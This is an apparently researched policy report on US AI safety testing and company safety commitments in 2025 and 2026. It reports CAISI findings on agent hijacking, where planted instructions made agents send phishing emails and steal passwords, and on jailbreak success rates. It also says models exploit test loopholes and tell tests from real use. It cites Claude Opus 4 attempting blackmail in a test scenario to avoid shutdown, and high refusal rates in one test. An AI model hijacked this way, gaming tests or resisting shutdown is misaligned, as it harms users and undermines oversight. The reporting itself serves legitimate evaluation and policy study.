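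The new agreements cover tests before and after a model's release. Developers may supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). If a model refuses to discuss a pathogen, testers learn little about what information an attacker could get from it by finding a way round the refusal. NIST's March slides describe similar terms in the agreements in place by then, including a waiver of companies' terms of service so that CAISI could try to break their models' protections.

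According to the slides, the companies will also get "confidential sharing of evaluation results." This helps developers fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them, but it does not commit CAISI to publishing its findings. No company has to sign, and the published descriptions include no provision for delaying a release after a bad result.

CAISI has different agreements with organisations that build tests, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the research organisation RAND, and Scale AI, which signed up in February 2025, between the revocation and the renaming. The Scale partnership took twenty months to produce its first benchmark. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. The government picked the subject, and Scale tested about 30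 frontier models. They typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

### From American models to Chinese ones

The list of CAISI's publications on NIST's website shows a clear change in which models it writes about.

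| Published | Model evaluated | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded version (with the UK institute) | Anthropic, US |
| Late 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI, US |
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek, China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China |
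| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI, China |
| After 14 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China |

In the first of its evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks.

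CAISI tested for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The key findings also cover propaganda, price and downloads, but not back doors.

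Lutnick's summary was that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." This is fair for security but overstates the gap in ability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* lists scores for some of the same models on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 outscored gpt-oss, an American model that anyone can download, on six and trailed it only on the two cyber tests. It also outscored Opus 4 on three benchmarks but scored below GPT-5 on all eight.

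Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI measured the model's political censorship in four languages and found large differences between them. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how independent testing can add to a developer's own results. DeepSeek's figures put the model about level with American models released two months earlier, while NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) put it about eight months behind. Part of the difference comes from tests that developers had not seen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI also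 reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that the office did not exist just to advertise American AI.

By July 2026 the gap looked smaller in cyber abilities, the area that most worried security officials. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaking better than other Chinese open models, but blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American ones. CAISI added that anyone who runs an open model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

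A week later CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. They finished it seven days after the model's launch and before Moonshot's planned deadline for making it available to download. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, whereas the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

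The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access and told it to. They cautioned that the simulation had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

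### Tests of American models out of public view

The testers in the Kimi K3 assessment ran American models with system-level safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. This is strong evidence that government testing of American models continued, with considerable help from their developers, although the British institute may have arranged some of the access. The published text groups the American results under "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and gives them mainly to show how far behind Kimi K3 was.

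NIST's list includes a 2025 item about working with American developers, but no evaluation devoted to an American model since o1. The earlier tests examined Claude and o1 before their release, and the government published its assessments. With five companies signed up, CAISI can now examine many more American models than the institute could in 2024, but the public learns less about each one.

According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed. The Associated Press also said that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but that claim is too broad. The GLM-5.3 evaluation came out after the middle of August, and on 24 November, after the Associated Press report, CAISI published draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. It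 is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

The same report raised a more serious concern about independence. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Neither effect is visible yet, and softened or suppressed findings would be hard to detect because CAISI usually keeps its results on American models confidential.

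### The same mission or new priorities?

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the renaming as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In his statement, which MacKenzie published in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he pointed to CAISI's focus on security flaws, model evaluation and risks from both domestic and foreign models. Carson's organisation lobbies for AI safeguards, so it had an interest in encouraging the administration to continue the institute's work. But later events mostly support him, since CAISI still tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and weapons, got access to models from three more frontier companies and kept working with the British.

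In a July 2025 article listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, Carvao argued that the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities". He contrasted an approach based on "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" with one that put innovation, speed and competitiveness first. He was right about accountability. CAISI, which had not yet published any evaluations of Chinese models when he wrote, has since used its public reports mainly to measure America's lead over China. He was also right that long-term risks were dropped from the official remit, though the 2026 guidance on incidents during training and evaluation suggests that some of that concern has returned under another heading.

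Seth and Sankarapu group the renaming with the British name change and the summits' move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact". They think each change had its own cause, but that together the changes moved public attention away from checking for catastrophic risks before release. Their claim is about the "dominant public frame" and is compatible with Carson's claim about the work. In the month their paper appeared, CAISI signed up Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release checks of this kind.

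By late October 2026, the government had renamed the body again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Federal agencies had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term that some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). NIST's November guidance used the new term in its title, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Scale had also set out to measure uplift with DualChem, in a partnership that began when the body was still the AI Safety Institute.

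Carson welcomed the change in 2025 on the condition that lawmakers give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". Seventeen months later, CAISI had $10 million a year, an acting director with another full-time job, and no power to make a company hand over a model.

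## Did testing, safety policies and disclosure at the companies weaken in 2025?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the best measurement of what companies were doing just before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they scored all 16 signatories of the White House voluntary commitments on evidence the companies had published by 31 December 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

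### The position at the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments. The pledge on red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether a company attacks its own models to find flaws, whether it brings in outsiders to do so, and whether the tests cover all the risks named in the pledge. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed it met the indicator. Press reports, leaks and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

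The six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest. OpenAI ranked first, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. xAI had not signed the commitments, so it has no score.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. Some may have protected their weights well but not disclosed how, since a detailed description could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three available points, so a company could evidently publish something useful about its protections.

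Some high scores are also misleading. The average score for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio received the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

This study can show a change after January 2025 only if someone repeats it with the same indicators and later evidence. Otherwise, the evidence for 2025 has to come from the companies' policies, tests, publications and staff, and it is much better for some of these than for others.

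### Rewritten safety policies

More companies had a frontier safety policy at the end of 2025 than at the start. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one during the year. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had no such policy in 2024, so even a weak first version added some commitments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had policies, so the question for them is whether the new versions promised more or less than the old ones.

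*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of companies' safety policies, commitment by commitment. A change counted if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a test result. The table gives the results for revisions in 2025, with Anthropic's October 2024 revision for comparison.

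| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or moved to another document | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 (April 2025) | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google, version 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, February draft to August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

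These counts weight minor and major commitments equally. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. None of this is likely to reverse the result for OpenAI, where weaker commitments outnumbered stronger ones by fifteen to one. The results for Google and xAI are less lopsided, especially if new commitments count in their favour.

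Anthropic's October 2024 revision shows that companies were loosening their policies before Trump won the election. Anthropic had originally committed to pausing training or delaying releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In the revision, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI published the beta version of its policy in December 2023, so the April 2025 revision covers sixteen months of changes, and Biden was president for most of that time. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" capability if, for instance, it could give someone with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" capability if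 it could create a new route to severe harm, such as by helping an expert develop a novel and highly dangerous pathogen. Safeguards are then required even during development, and OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had determined what those safeguards should be.

OpenAI kept regular testing for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and models' ability to replicate themselves, into a new research category. It promised to study these risks further, but not to test every major model for them. Biden's order had required companies to report any tests they had run for self-replication. OpenAI said that it did not yet understand self-replication well enough to test for it regularly, and that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings.

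OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the policy. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and said persuasion did not fit its criteria. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this change made testing for disinformation risks voluntary instead of mandatory.

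OpenAI also weakened its commitment to outside testing, though this change received less attention. In the beta version, OpenAI had said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. In the 2025 version, it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". According to Zhu, OpenAI did not list this change in its twelve-item change log.

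Several additions strengthened OpenAI's policy. The company introduced a "Safeguards Report", which sets out how a model could cause severe harm, what protections are in place and how well they work. It committed to testing versions of a model that almost never refuse a request, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The policy also covers powerful AI agents that OpenAI uses only internally.

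#### When a rival takes more risk

The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are stronger.

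The argument for such a provision is that strict safeguards at one company achieve less if anyone can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite the Frontier Model Forum's point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. They also warn that if companies measure their risk against each other, one company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to follow.

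OpenAI's conditions limit this effect but do not remove it. A company that always stays slightly safer than its least careful rival can still end up with weak protections. The most useful condition is that OpenAI must announce publicly that it has used the provision, because outsiders would then know. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the short summary on OpenAI's website, lists the provision among the main changes.

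Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision since October 2024, before OpenAI wrote its rule, and Google added one in September 2025. Meta's first policy, from February 2025, applies its strictest threshold only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic outcome, so whether a model meets it also depends on what other models can do.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) judged OpenAI's policy more harshly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They examined what each passage would allow, encourage or compel OpenAI to do, and concluded that the policy compels nothing, since the chief executive can reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group or decide without consulting it. They also compared the policy with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that OpenAI prioritized testing in only a few.

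Coggins and colleagues are right about the chief executive's power, although a committee of the board oversees these decisions. But almost any voluntary policy would fail the same test, since a company can always ignore its own document. The list of 24 categories includes unfair discrimination, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which OpenAI never meant this policy to cover. Coggins and colleagues examined only the 2025 version, so their findings cannot show that OpenAI's policy had weakened.

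#### Google and xAI

Google revised its policy twice in 2025, in February and September. Zhu did not trace the February revision, so the counts for Google leave out the changes made to its 2024 policy that month. In September, Google made several firm statements vaguer. One threshold had applied to models that made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. Google replaced the dates and the number with a reference to "historical rates". It had also said that it "will" update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, in light of new tests and threats, but now said that it "may" do so if it thought this necessary.

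Google also widened its policy by adding harmful manipulation as a risk to test for. Five months earlier, under the same federal government, OpenAI had dropped persuasion, a closely related risk, from its own policy.

xAI's safety policy of August 2025 was in some ways weaker than the February draft it replaced. In the draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and that it "may" notify law enforcement. Stelling and colleagues note that the August version also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds.

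#### Anthropic

Zhu did not trace Anthropic's two revisions of 2025, so they have no comparable counts. The first, in March, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop chemical or biological weapons. The second, on 14 May, narrowed a security standard. It no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

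A company may have good reasons to correct a standard just before using it, because that is when its engineers learn what they can achieve. The timing also made it easier for Anthropic to meet its own requirement. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of the May revision, so readers could see what it had changed.

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. Anthropic describes this framework as its way of meeting legal requirements and keeps the older policy as its voluntary standard. It has since replaced the December text and removed the original from the site that hosted it. Anthropic lists the later changes, but, as Zhu points out, readers cannot check that list against the original.

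#### What the companies announced

Much of this was missing or unclear in the companies' own summaries. OpenAI weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments, and its public account either left out 19 of these changes or described them too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed. The same was true of all 17 commitments that Google weakened, removed or moved. Google announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but it had removed the number from one of them. xAI published no account of its changes.

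Comparing the companies' press releases would make 2025 look like a better year for safety policies than comparing the policies themselves does. Zhu does not claim that the companies meant to hide anything. The people who write these summaries may emphasize what they have added because they are proudest of it.

### Shorter tests and stronger safeguards

On 11 April 2025, four days before OpenAI published its new policy, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time it gave people to test its models. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) said the time had fallen from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

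In its new policy, OpenAI said it was releasing models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Every covered model would go through automated tests, and experts would carry out slower "deep dives" when the Safety Advisory Group asked for more evidence. An automated test that takes an afternoon may give the same information as a manual one that takes a month, so a shorter test period does not necessarily mean weaker testing.

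But automated tests measure only what their designers thought of in advance. OpenAI called them "proxies" for dangerous capabilities and said that the deep dives were meant to check them. Outside testers with a few days have little chance to find a problem that nobody expected. The reports are evidence that outsiders and specialists had less time, but they cannot show how much work OpenAI's own staff did or how many dangerous abilities the shorter tests missed. The comparison with GPT-4 also covers two years, so some of the cut in testing time may have come before January 2025.

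City AM also reported that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons. OpenAI's actions that summer are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as having High capability in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

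Anthropic had taken a similar step on 22 May with Claude Opus 4. After testing the model, the company could not rule out that it would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic therefore activated a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for the first time. These included automated filters that block dangerous weapons information in conversations, and stronger defences against theft of the model's weights, such as limits on how much data can leave the systems that store them.

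Bengio and colleagues describe this as a wider pattern, in which several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would seriously help novices. These decisions are the clearest evidence that safety work became stronger in some areas during 2025. No federal rule required them, and they cost the companies money and annoyed some legitimate users. The companies were following their own written policies, which promised these safeguards if a test result came close to a threshold.

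Part of this increase was a response to more capable models. OpenAI wrote in April that its models had so far been safe to release largely because they were not yet capable enough to do severe harm. As models became more capable, the new safeguards had to replace that limit, so their existence does not prove that users and the public were safer than a year before.

OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily than Claude with simulated misuse, though OpenAI's o3 performed well. In one test of factual accuracy, OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions when unsure of the answer, while its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes.

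In the exercise, people with the skill to find flaws and a commercial reason to look for them checked each company's models. This did not replace testing before release, because the public could already use the models. Neither company had to repeat the exercise.

Independent testers also gained more access to unreleased models. Seth and Sankarapu list METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Britain's AI Security Institute among the organisations that expanded their voluntary access. They also describe a retreat in research on what happens inside a model. Google DeepMind moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer its models towards simpler methods with more immediate uses, while Anthropic continued the more ambitious work. DeepMind's shift was partly a scientific judgement, since several studies had found that a leading technique performed worse than simpler ones.

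At the same time, the results of behavioural tests became harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguished tests from real use and more often exploited loopholes in the tests. A company could therefore learn less from the same tests in 2025 than in 2024.

### Late, missing and fuller system cards

In 2025 Google, OpenAI and xAI each released a major model without publishing a system card that day. A system card published at release lets outsiders check a company's safety claims before many people depend on the model.

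Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March, calling this first version experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. The delay did not breach Google's frontier safety policy, which did not promise model cards. It was harder to reconcile with the White House voluntary commitments, in which Google had promised public reports on significant new models.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying that the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. The next day, in the summary of its new policy, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". OpenAI itself decides which models are at the frontier, and so which models the promise covers. GPT-4.1 was less capable than the company's best reasoning models, which supports its explanation. But developers could build products on GPT-4.1, and they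 had less safety information about it than about the models OpenAI classed as frontier.

xAI's case was the clearest breach. It released Grok 4 in July without a model card, and Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed in its own policy to sharing evaluation results. It published a card on 20 August, about six weeks after the release.

Anthropic disclosed more about its safety tests in 2025. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages and included a long assessment of whether the model would deceive people or resist being replaced. In one fictional scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Many news organisations reported this result, which embarrassed Anthropic. The public knew about it only because the company had published it.

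### Three indices with different answers

Several groups regularly grade AI companies, and their results for 2025 seem to conflict. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI better grades in July 2025 than in December 2024. SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their research, rated twelve safety policies and gave none more than 34%.

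| Company | Transparency Index, change from 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2024 to July 2025 | SaferAI's rating of the safety policy, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −5 points | C to C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | −14 points | D+ to C | 33% |
| Google | −6 points | D+ to C− | 20% |
| Meta | −29 points | F to D | 21% |
| xAI | First scored in 2025, at 14 out of 100 | D− to D | 16% |

This is partly because the indices measure different things. Wan and colleagues cover a model's whole supply chain, including training data, energy use, user data and effects on the economy. Companies were most secretive about data, computing power and how people used their models. They usually published results from tests of capabilities and risks, although often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. A company can therefore lose many points on this index for not disclosing where its data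 came from, even if it reports as much as before about biological weapons. The AI Safety Index covers safety research, governance and policies for severe risks, so a company could raise its score by publishing its first frontier safety policy, as Meta did.

Changes in method also contributed to the fall in the average score. Wan and colleagues replaced many of their 100 indicators and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Adding these companies explains some of the fall in the average, but not the lower scores for Meta and OpenAI, which were scored in both years. The new indicators may account for some of those two companies' losses. But Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to publish, which a change of indicators can't explain.

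The way the researchers collected information also changed. In 2024 every company they scored submitted a report, and many used it to publish facts for the first time. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers had to gather the evidence themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Anthropic's five-point drop may therefore partly reflect its decision not to submit a report, which was itself a small step away from transparency.

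Wan and colleagues published their previous edition in May 2024, eight months before the revocation, so a company could have become more secretive while Biden was still president. The Future of Life Institute's two editions are much closer to the revocation, but the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33 between them, so a rise from D+ to C may reflect better conduct, easier questions or both.

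SaferAI's ratings cannot show whether companies' safety practices weakened in 2025, because the 2024 and 2025 rounds assessed different things. The first round covered everything a company had published. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues assessed only the safety policies, because they saw a policy as a lasting commitment and a system card as a description of one model at one time. They scored each policy on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. An AI company would struggle to meet all of these, so a low score does not by itself show carelessness. But a policy combining the best existing practice from all twelve companies would score 54%, so every company could have improved its policy by adopting rules its competitors already had.

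They also re-scored Google and xAI after both revised their policies during the study, and both lost points on the criteria the revisions affected. This is the only comparison over time in the three projects that used a fixed method, and its result agrees with Zhu's counts.

### Safety staff

OpenAI closed two well-known safety teams in 2024. In 2025, the main public change was in who led its work on catastrophic risks. In April, Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of preparedness, the job most closely tied to the Preparedness Framework. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had by then led the Safety Advisory Group for two months and was in effect in charge of all the governance work.

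OpenAI replaced the leader of the group that recommends whether a model is safe to release, and did not tell the public. The group kept working, but OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in late December, which suggests that it had not found a lasting arrangement.

There is even less evidence for the other companies. None publishes a regular count of its safety staff, and such a count would be hard to interpret because an engineer who builds filters against weapons requests may work on a product team, while a "safety" team may spend most of its time on spam. News outlets report departures and team closures, but they usually do not report that a company has hired twenty people to run tests, so the public record probably makes staffing look worse than it was.

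The policies do show how much companies disclosed about who makes decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail a senior officer responsible for its safety policy. Google had named three internal councils that could review its decisions, but in September it replaced their names with "appropriate governance function". The councils may have continued unchanged, but an outsider could no longer tell which body was responsible, or notice if Google abolished one.

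### The evidence by company

The table compares the end of 2025 with the end of 2024. "Unknown" means there is too little public evidence to judge.

| Company | Safety policy | Testing and safeguards | Disclosure | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weaker overall, with some useful additions | Weaker on time for testers; stronger on biological safeguards | Weaker | Unknown; change of leader |
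| Anthropic | Weaker on theft by insiders; stronger on the range of risks | Stronger | Stronger on safety tests; slightly weaker on general transparency | Unknown |
| Google | Weaker after September, apart from the addition of manipulation | Unknown | Weaker | Unknown |
| Meta | Stronger, because it had no policy in 2024 | Unknown | Weaker on general transparency | Unknown |
| xAI | Stronger than in 2024, when it had none; weaker than its February draft | Unknown | Unknown for lack of an earlier score; broke its own promise on Grok 4 | Unknown |

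No company weakened in every column or strengthened in every column. Anthropic has the best record and OpenAI the most mixed. The judgement on OpenAI partly reflects how much is known about it, because its testers and former employees talked to journalists more than those at Google or Meta did. Another company marked "unknown" could have made a similar cut in testing time.

The columns also differ in how much an outsider could check. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy, or a model's release date with the date of its system card. It is much harder to find out how many hours a company spent on tests, whether it delayed a model because of the results, or how often determined users got past the new biological filters. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may be careful in practice despite a vague policy, or may not follow a strong one. None of the twelve companies they rated had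 committed to letting outside testers publish their findings without interference.

A former OpenAI employee wrote to Obsolete that information about safety procedures was kept in separate parts of the company: "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

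## What other rules pressed on the companies after the order was gone?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in California on 7 January 2025, thirteen days before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom then convened a working group to suggest how the state should regulate frontier models. Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53 after the group reported, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. SB 53 was the first US state law specifically for frontier AI safety, and Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

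### What California, New York and the EU require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden had used. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers:

- publish a framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risks;
- publish a report before making a new frontier model available;
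- send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents, but only the largest have to publish a framework. The law firm ZwillGen describes these incidents as model behaviour that causes or materially risks death, serious injury or loss of control over the system. A company has 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to another firm, Fisher Phillips. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year. Companies may not stop employees from disclosing information that gives them reasonable cause to believe the public is in danger.

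California lets each company write its own safety framework and sets no minimum level of safety, but a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, whereas before 2026 a company that ignored its own safety policy mainly risked embarrassment.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act will require large developers to publish their safety policies and report incidents within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

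The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Signatories have to write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before releasing it. The code is detailed enough that METR (2025) could use it as the main basis for an imaginary company's sample framework.

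The Act requires developers to report serious incidents, whether or not they have signed the code. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that this duty depends on how regulators read a single definition. It adds that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law covers. The European duty has been in force for more than a year but has not produced all the reports its supporters expected.

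### Comparison with the reports Biden required

| | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2024 to January 2025 | From January 2026 | From August 2025 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Safety policy | Not required | Published | Sent to the AI Office |
| New models | Test results sent to the Commerce Department | Published report | Report sent to the AI Office |
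| Safety incidents | Not covered | Reported to the state | Reported to the AI Office |
| Planned training runs | Reported | Not covered | Reported once the company knows a model will pass the threshold |
| Large computing clusters | Reported | Not covered | Not covered |

The European rules are the closest to the order Trump revoked, because they also require companies to give a government office confidential information about large models before release. Within seven months of the revocation, American companies that offered such models in Europe had to give the EU much of the information they no longer had to give the US government. California requires less advance notice but makes more of the information public, so researchers and journalists can read the kinds of documents that the Commerce Department had to keep secret. Neither set of rules replaced the order's requirement to report computing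 clusters.

### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It preferred federal rules but argued that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." On 19 December it published its Frontier Compliance Framework, becoming the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

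The compliance framework describes how Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and responds to incidents. Much of this was already in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. By July 2026 that policy had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic says the framework also covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation.

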